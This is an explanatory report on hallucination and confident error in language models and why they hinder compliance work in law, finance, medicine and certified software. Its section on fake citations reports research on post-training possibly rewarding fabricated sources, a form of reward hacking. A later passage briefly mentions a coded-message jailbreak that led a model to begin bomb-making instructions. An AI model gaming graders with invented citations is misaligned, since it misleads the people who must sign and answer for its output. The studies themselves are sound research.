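# Hallucination and confident error in language models as a barrier to compliance work

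## What hallucination is, and why compliance work is sensitive to it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to follow the words so far. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. In post-training, developers tune it on answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions and drafts documents. Neither stage gives the program a list of checked facts to read from. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes lawyers in the early wave of court sanctions who said they had taken the chatbot for something like Westlaw, a curated database of legal authorities.

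In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, and nothing in the wording of the answers marked them as guesses.

Each of those dates is a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement presented as fact that neither the facts nor the given sources support. Confident error is a broader category that covers any wrong output given without a sign of doubt. It includes code that runs but computes the wrong tax, a contract summary that leaves out the termination clause without saying so, and package hallucination, where generated code installs or imports a software library that does not exist.

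### Where the term begins and ends

Researchers have used "hallucination" in several senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source text. Later work extended it to false statements in general. The paper gives the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify the reference used to decide what is true, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Compliance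 work often settles both points in advance, since the reference is the statute in force, the ledger or the patient's chart.

Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination when the model expresses doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count, because a reader who sees "I am not sure, but maybe" at least knows to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined the term this way. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Much of the published evidence on hallucination therefore groups hedged errors with confident ones.

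Hallucinations also differ in where a checker has to look to find them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. If an article says that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says that the regulator rejected it, a checker needs only the article to find the error. If the model invents a court case, the checker has to search the law reports.

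Four other failures look much the same on the page.

Retrieval means giving the model documents or web pages to answer from, rather than relying on its memory alone. A retrieval mistake starts in the search step. If the search returns last year's lease template with an outdated notice period, the answer is wrong even though the model summarised the template faithfully.

Researchers differ on whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data stop in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became false after the Paris games of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not class it as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* (Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues) does list superseded rules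 among the hallucinations that concern the accounting firm. The distinction does not matter to a client who files under a repealed rule, because the answer is a confident error under either definition.

In a reasoning slip, the model has the facts right but gets a step wrong. For example, it correctly quotes a 30-day deadline running from 10 March but calculates the end date as 19 April instead of 9 April. The distinction between reasoning slips and hallucinations is not firm either. Kalai and colleagues count it as a hallucination when DeepSeek-V3, over ten trials, counts two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

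A liar believes one thing and states another in order to mislead, like a trader who knows a position has lost money but reports a profit. A hallucination requires no such belief. Some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" because, they argue, a model does not misperceive anything and is simply indifferent to truth (cited in Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*).

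### Compliance-oriented work

Compliance-oriented work is work whose output must meet an external rule, and where someone must be able to show that it does. It has a rule, a named person or firm that answers for the output, and a record that others can inspect. These three features appear in fields that otherwise have little in common.

| Field | Output | External rule | Who answers for it | Record open to inspection |
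|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A brief filed in court | Court rules on candour and citation | The lawyer who signs | The filing, with every citation open to look-up |
| Banking | A report of a suspicious transaction | Anti-money-laundering law | The bank and its responsible officer | The case file, which supervisors can open |
| Medicine | A hospital discharge summary | Clinical and record-keeping standards | The physician who signs | The patient's record |
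| Safety-critical software | Flight-control code | An aviation certification standard | The manufacturer | Documents that trace each requirement to code and tests |

A false statement in these four settings may breach a rule, whereas in a brainstorming session it causes only a moment's confusion. Whoever signed the document is responsible for the breach, and an opponent or inspector can find it in the record years later. The EY paper makes the same point about audit and tax, where an invented regulation or a misstated accounting principle can have regulatory and financial consequences even if the inaccuracy is minor. According to the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Deloitte had to repay the Australian government part of the price of a report that contained allegedly AI-generated mistakes.

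Much of this work also requires claims to be grounded, meaning that the cited source exists and says what the claim says. A reference failure occurs when the source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it, and a content failure occurs when the source exists but does not support the claim. Content failures can be subtle. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools newsroom-style questions about a set of 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More typically, a tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as fact, or described a document's intended audience with no basis in the text. Someone who checked only that each source existed would have missed these errors.

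### The barrier argument

The case that hallucination is a barrier to using models for such work rests on four premises.

1. Models make confident errors at a rate that matters.
2. Nobody can tell which outputs are wrong without checking them.
3. The rules require an accountable person to check.
4. Checking costs a large share of what doing the work would cost.

If all four hold, the net gain from using the model is small or negative. In symbols,

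net gain = T − (G + V + R + E)

where T is the cost of doing the work without the model and G the cost of generating the draft. V is the verification cost: the time and money spent establishing whether the output is right, apart from producing or repairing it. R is the cost of repair, and E is the expected cost of residual errors, meaning those that remain after checking.

Suppose a memo with 40 factual claims takes ten hours to write by hand, and a model drafts it in a few minutes. If each claim takes 12 minutes to verify, checking takes eight hours, so the model saves at most two hours, before any time spent fixing errors. At three minutes a claim, checking takes two hours and the model saves just under eight. The time saved therefore depends heavily on premise 4, which is a question of measurement. Premise 2 is the reason all 40 claims need checking. If the one false claim were marked,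 the checker would need only 12 minutes.

The closest published version of the argument concerns lawyers. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that lawyers' duties of honesty to the court cancel much of AI's apparent savings, because the need to verify by hand rises with efficiency, often leaving negligible net value. He concludes, in a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, that people grossly overestimate AI's value to legal practice because they underestimate the cost of verification. In the University of Auckland article, he rightly calls this claim a hypothesis. A practitioner replying in the online legal magazine Slaw (*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, 2025) objects that the paper offers no new empirical evidence, and adds that firms adopt these tools for parts of a file, so a poor result in legal research does not show that they lack value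 for other tasks.

There is more evidence for premises 2 and 3. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, and found that the detectors flagged openly doubtful answers more often than confident errors, which readers most need flagged. Readers do not reliably catch these errors themselves, since they over-rely on wrong answers in confident language, according to research that Müller and colleagues review. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) observes that physicians still review AI-drafted clinical documents because patients' safety depends on it, and that lawyers check AI-drafted briefs because courts have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it.

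*From Process to Evidence* (2026) shows how the two premises combine. A lawyer with a machine-drafted filing could check whether the quotations are faithful, whether the argument overstates its authorities, or whether the analysis is sound. Each check takes time, and she has no evidence about where this tool tends to fail on this task, so she must verify everything or accept a significant risk. On this account, Premise 2 seems less fixed, because good measurements of where a tool fails would give her grounds to check some things lightly.

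### Four denominators

Premise 1 refers to a hallucination rate, which is the share of outputs that are hallucinated. The rate is meaningful only with a stated denominator. Four denominators are in common use: claims, responses, documents, and questions the model did not answer correctly.

A claim is a single factual statement that someone can check on its own. A response is one reply from the model and may contain dozens of claims. A document is the finished memo, report or filing, and may draw on many responses. If one response in 20 contains an error and an audit report uses ten responses, about 40% of such reports will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them.

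The share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error can fall by different amounts. OpenAI measured both on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For its model o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses had at least one major wrong claim. For the later gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the response rate fell by a larger proportion. With a more recent model, the response rate fell by less than the claim rate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. A compliance officer who read only the 33% figure would therefore overestimate the improvement in full responses. The test used prompts on which users had already reported mistakes. If the older model's responses often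 had two or three errors each, removing one would still leave a faulty response. Longer responses from the newer model would have the same effect.

The fourth denominator needs the idea of abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Imagine 100 questions, of which a model gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its error rate is 10% of all questions. It is 17% of the questions it answered, and 20% of those it did not answer correctly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls the first of these the hallucination rate and reports the second separately. The third is the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), a test of 6,000 hard factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis:

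hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

This figure measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not the chance that a given answer is false. It is relevant to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or internal confidence matches how often it is right. In the test's first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Haiku to about 22%. But Haiku also gave far fewer right answers, so the share of each model's answers that were wrong was similar, at about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku, leaving aside partly correct answers. Users had about as much reason to check an answer from one model as from the other. Haiku's advantage came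 from the many questions it left unanswered.

### From claims to documents

Test results often come per claim, while the person who signs answers for the whole document. The conversion is short. If each claim is wrong with probability p, it is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, all n claims in a document are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is

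1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, a memo of 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. With p at 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. To bring it down to 1%, the model would have to get no more than about one claim in 4,000 wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. A model that misreads a definition on page one will probably repeat the mistake in every paragraph that relies on it. When errors cluster like this, the formula overstates the share of faulty documents. In the earlier example of a 40-claim memo and a 1% error rate, if errors always came 40 at a time, only 1% of memos would be faulty, but every claim in those memos would be wrong. If no memo had more than one error, 40% would be faulty. Real documents fall somewhere in between.

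*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides figures for a rough test of the formula. The study examined eight legal question-answering systems, all with retrieval, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or failed to support it. The best system, which used GPT-5, averaged 17.9 claims per answer on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated. The formula predicts that 24% of its answers would contain a hallucination, and the study found 20.1%. A much weaker system, built on the small open model Llama3-8B, averaged 6.1 claims per answer on questions about a national civil code, and 17.9% of its claims were hallucinated. The formula predicts 70% for this system, but the study found 45.8%. Independence was therefore a fair approximation for the better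 system but a poor one for the weaker, although variation in answer length also throws the predictions off somewhat.

Clustering also affects how likely a spot check is to find an error. A reviewer who verifies ten of a memo's 40 claims at random has a 25% chance of catching a lone error, and a 70% chance of catching at least one of four. The evidence is mixed on which case is typical. Hagar and colleagues found that faulty responses averaged four hallucinations for Google's Gemini, three for its NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, though they studied only 40 responses, all annotated by a single author. In the larger legal study, most faulty answers contained exactly one unsupported claim, which a spot check will usually miss.

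## Why training produces fluent false statements

The fullest explanation of why models state falsehoods fluently covers both pretraining and how developers grade models afterwards. Kalai and colleagues, the group behind the birthday question, set it out in September 2025, when three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The explanation bears on premise 1 of the barrier argument because it predicts which kinds of statement a model will get wrong and whether better training could prevent these errors.

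### Sorting statements and writing them

Models make some false statements because they repeat mistakes from web pages in their training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, would make errors even if every statement in its training text were true.

The proof has to account for models that never err, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites training documents word for word. Neither achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the whole range of text that people write, in the right proportions.

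The proof compares writing with an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half of them false ones picked at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement: if the probability is above a certain threshold, count the statement as valid, and otherwise as invalid. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, by at least this much:

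err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the half-and-half pile that the model puts in the wrong group, using a threshold of 1/|E|.
- V is the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- δ measures miscalibration in a narrow sense. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

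For example, suppose a model only states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up. Ignoring leap years, it can make 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The training text included 800 of the birthdays, which the model repeats correctly. It has no information about the other 200 people, so for each of them it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

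Each of these guesses has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the sorter rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the true half of the pile, so err_iiv is 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. The term |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. δ is zero, because 80% of the model's output and 80% of the real statements lie above the threshold. The bound is 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

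The factor of two arises because true statements make up only half the pile, so a true statement that the sorter rejects counts for half as much there as in real text. Since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, nearly all the probability that the model should have given to the rejected truths goes to falsehoods instead.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. If the model put too much or too little of its total probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to reduce δ. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse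 after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each.

### Facts that appear once

In the example, the number of missing birthdays was known, but for real training text it has to be estimated. Kalai and Vempala (2024) do this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a randomly chosen mention of a birthday is deleted from the training text, and it was the only mention of that birthday, the remaining text has no trace of the fact. The share of mentions that are one-offs is therefore a good estimate of how often the next birthday to come up will be one the model has never seen.

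From this comes the best-known figure in the 2025 paper. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose subject appears only once. |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the corrections subtract about one percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% gives an estimate of 19%. With a million examples, they subtract about 12 points. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises what it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is no higher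 than about the singleton rate, so the estimate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve when the corrections are small.

The result explains why models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong but often get an ordinary person's birthday wrong, since it may appear only in one obituary. Another example from the paper is the minutes of town meetings. Much of a compliance file consists of similarly obscure facts, such as the date of one permit or the outcome of a minor enforcement case.

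This statistical explanation fits invented references less well. People publish articles and judgments for others to read, and the same title appears in databases, on personal pages and in later citations. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the cause is limited capacity, since a network has to store titles along with everything else it learns, and does so less reliably than a database would. If they are right, looking references up should help a great deal, even in a database built only from the training text.

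Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models from the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" for a similar reason, because it receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

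### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to say when it does not know, but it has not fully done so.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Saying "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply can score three or four, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can score five or six.

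The *Nature* version shows the effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

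When both models were then told to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7%, so only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right. On an ordinary leaderboard, those answers would have moved GPT-5-mini from second place to first.

The proposed remedy is an old one from school examinations: take points off for wrong answers. Several Indian entrance examinations do this, and the American SAT once did. The size of the penalty determines how sure a candidate should be before answering. Let c be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns c − (1 − c)L points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when

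c > L/(1 + L)

To place the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, a slip), and at 0.9 it is 9. An office that wants an answer only when the model is 99% likely to be right should deduct 99 points for each error. Applied to the first set of results for the two OpenAI models, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

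| Confidence required (t) | Penalty per wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −670.6 | −171.2 | 0 |

The ranking reverses once a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns. Both models would then have scored higher on these questions by not answering. However, nobody had told the models about the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues consider telling them essential. They want each question to include the scoring rule for wrong answers, so that a model can limit its guesses to questions where guessing is harmless.

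Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested to see whether the scoring rule would change which models look good. As a simple safeguard, each model answered a question twice, independently, then compared the two answers and declined if they disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. The other three models also made fewer errors and lost some accuracy. A developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard in all four cases. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. But stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious, since all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard.

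### How well the incentive account holds up

The benchmark survey shows how the field grades models, but not how strongly those grades shape training, because laboratories choose their own rewards and seldom publish them. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing that link.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares open models before and after post-training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here the measure is whether an answer looks well sourced, and a grader who does not check the sources cannot tell an invented one from a real one. Naboulsi registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve models at various stages of training.

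Naboulsi found that post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. Naboulsi also built an automatic grader that scored citations only on surface features, not on whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained model's output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

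These results are consistent with training that rewards the look of scholarship, but Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce citations, real or fabricated, when a user asked for them. The fabrication rates are also uncertain because an AI judge checked the citations using web search. Its searches worked poorly for part of the study, so it marked some real works as fabricated.

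Naboulsi notes that proving the incentive account would require changing the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment, though on question answering instead of citations. When training gave a moderate reward for "I don't know", models gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, and the larger models kept their performance best. This is better evidence for the incentive account than a survey of benchmarks, because the experiment changed the reward itself.

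Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test that always states a penalty differs from ordinary use. The three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess". A firm that builds its own compliance tool is better placed than an ordinary user because it can write the penalty into the standing instructions. But given how the four models scored at the higher penalties, the firm should not expect the instruction to work by itself.

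### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They reject the claim, which people sometimes make, that the Is-It-Valid bound proves models will always hallucinate. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The birthday example shows how such a program can avoid errors despite the bound. Suppose the model with 200 missing birthdays now says "I don't know" for those people. Its error rate falls to zero. But all of its output now lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the real statements, because the real text gives a date for those 200 people. δ has therefore risen from zero to 20%, and the bound no longer forces any errors. The model is now more truthful but matches the training text less closely.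 Post-training can make this change, and OpenAI reported that it left GPT-4 with fewer hallucinations and worse calibration.

Stronger claims of inevitability come from the theory of computation. Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as a disagreement between a computable model and a computable "ground truth", where a program could in principle work out either one. They prove that every such model must disagree with the ground truth on at least one input, as Müller and colleagues summarise. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a version of the proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list all possible models and all possible questions in order, then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one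 question.

The argument is valid, but it allows the truth to be any computable function, including one built to contradict the models. It does not show that the text of a tax code or the date of a judgment is such a function. It guarantees only one wrong answer per model, out of infinitely many questions. "I don't know" also counts as wrong, because the truth is defined to always have a definite answer.

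Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions. Their printed construction does not establish this, since it matches each model with only one question. Their next argument, which uses the halting problem, is sounder. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could store the right answers for those in a table, and the model and table together would be the procedure Turing ruled out. So a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues point out that questions such as "Will this loop terminate?" occur in software work. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many multiples of a million,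 and they make up only one in a million whole numbers. The proof also does not apply to a reviewer who can reply "cannot determine".

A third line of work studies the conflict between validity and breadth. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), a learner sees only valid examples from an unknown language, one after another, and must eventually produce new examples that are also valid. The learner can do this, but it may have to restrict itself to a small part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study how general this conflict is. Kalai and colleagues describe the two papers as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

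Someone who drafts regulatory filings might gladly accept the loss of range that a poet would find serious, since a tool that produces only a small set of well-tested clauses is still useful. These theorems also concern what a learner can achieve in the limit, with unlimited examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a particular system errs after a particular amount of training.

None of these results gives an error rate for a system in use. The Is-It-Valid bound comes closest because it gives a number, but that number applies to base models and to facts without any pattern. Systems in use have been through post-training, and many can search for documents or decline to answer, so support for premise 1 has to come from measuring them. Kalai and colleagues expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. How a model handles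 those questions depends on whether it has learned to decline.

### What happens inside the network

The statistical argument leaves out the model's internal workings. Researchers in interpretability, the study of those workings, have looked for the point at which a model starts to answer a question it should decline.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, or group of connected internal features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The circuit is active by default and leads the model to respond that it lacks the information to answer. When a question names something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities activate and suppress the circuit, and the model answers. When the question is about an unknown person, "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model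 declines to answer.

To check that these features caused the behaviour, the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then stated, fairly consistently, that he plays chess. The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Recognition can still suppress the default refusal, and the model fills in a plausible answer.

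On this account, the riskiest questions are about things the model half recognizes. This fits results from HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult questions in fields such as law and medicine, where models guess more often about obscure real items than about invented ones. An invented name is unlikely to activate the recognition features, but an obscure real one may activate them without the model recalling any facts about it. Compliance work involves many such items, including little-cited judgments and minor regulations with familiar-sounding titles.

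The circuit also complicates Naboulsi's design. He reasoned that a model cannot retrieve an obscure real source any better than one that does not exist, so a difference between the two cases would point to incentives. But recognition could produce the same difference without any incentive.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models from five families. Some of their questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". The difference between the two predicted whether the model went on to answer in 97.6% of cases. It favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging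 from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

A small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components, accounted for the decision to answer or decline. Components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, and their effect builds up. Those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse it. When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost never declined a question they could have answered. Amplifying the declining components even a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unsupported answers.

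The two studies found that Claude refuses by default unless recognition overrides the refusal, while the ten open models start with a push to answer and the correction comes late. This difference may arise because Anthropic trains Claude to decline when it lacks information, but the two groups also used different methods. Both groups agree that a model can carry a signal that it should decline and still answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components they had found, and its accuracy in choosing between answering and declining was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the model's own margin.

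Both findings have limits. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and a researcher needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Neither study examined anything like a 20-page audit memo.

### How an early error spreads

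A long document adds a further problem, because a model writes it one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model predicts each word from the text before it, including its own mistakes. Suppose a contract requires 30 days' notice, but the model writes 60 in its opening summary. A later paragraph calculates the deadline from 60 days, another warns that the client has missed it, and the conclusion recommends asking for a waiver. Each step follows from the one before, but all of them are wrong because they rely on the wrong notice period.

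Zhang and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing. They and others have suggested that writing token by token itself causes hallucination, since a model may begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala disagree in part. They point out that the token-by-token method does not force errors, because the formula above can represent any distribution over whole documents, including one that never makes a false statement. They accept that the method may contribute in practice, because real networks can do only limited computation per token. They also note that a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true completion, and that writers rarely break off to admit ignorance in training text, so a model that imitates this text will seldom do so either.

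In one experiment, Anthropic observed a related pressure in Claude after a coded message tricked the model into starting to give bomb-making instructions. Features that promote grammatical and consistent text kept it going, and it refused only after finishing the sentence. The experiment involved a safety rule rather than a factual mistake, but the same pressure would plausibly lead a model to finish a false statement and continue it in the next sentence.

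Errors that spread in this way are one source of the clustering that makes the simple formula for faulty documents inaccurate. They also weaken a common method of review, which is to check that the parts of a document agree. The summary of the notice clause will match the conclusion because both rest on the same wrong figure. Asking the model in the same conversation whether 30 days is correct is also unreliable, since its new answer depends partly on the old one. Checking the figure against the contract avoids the problem. A second draft from a fresh conversation may also help, as it did when Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, although two drafts can share a mistake that comes from training. Once the checker has found the wrong figure, the deadline, the warning and the recommendation based on it also need rewriting.

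## Confidence, calibration and saying "I don't know"

Premise 2 of the barrier argument is that nobody can tell which of a model's outputs are wrong without checking them. Whether that is true depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The usual starting point is calibration. Suppose a model gives a confidence figure for each of 100 answers. It gives 90% for 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives 60% for the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is ten points for the first group and zero for the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is six points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

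Good calibration alone does not help a checker much. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores do not show which 30% are wrong. A checker also needs the scores to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Probability, stated confidence and tone

A model's confidence can mean the probability that the network assigns to its words, the figure it gives when a user asks how sure it is, or the tone of its prose. These can differ. Suppose a model reading a badly drafted contract assigns a 55% probability to a 30-day notice period and 40% to a 60-day one. Its memo will probably read "The contract requires 30 days' notice", with no indication that 60 days was also likely. If the user asks how sure the model is, it may write 95%. The model generates that figure as it does any other text, and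 nothing forces it to match the 55%.

Pretraining keeps a language model's probabilities close to how often it is right, and post-training weakens this match. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, the expected calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 7.4 after it, but probabilities that are off by seven points on average are still informative.

Training does not apply a comparable correction to the model's stated confidence or its tone. Post-training rewards the finished answer, so if graders prefer assured prose, the model learns to write it. Unless developers add a separate reward, nothing in training ties "95% sure" to being right 95% of the time. Wei and colleagues (2024), who built the SimpleQA benchmark, found that models consistently overstated their confidence. Repetition was a better guide to accuracy. When they asked a model each question 100 times,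 the answers that recurred most often were more likely to be right.

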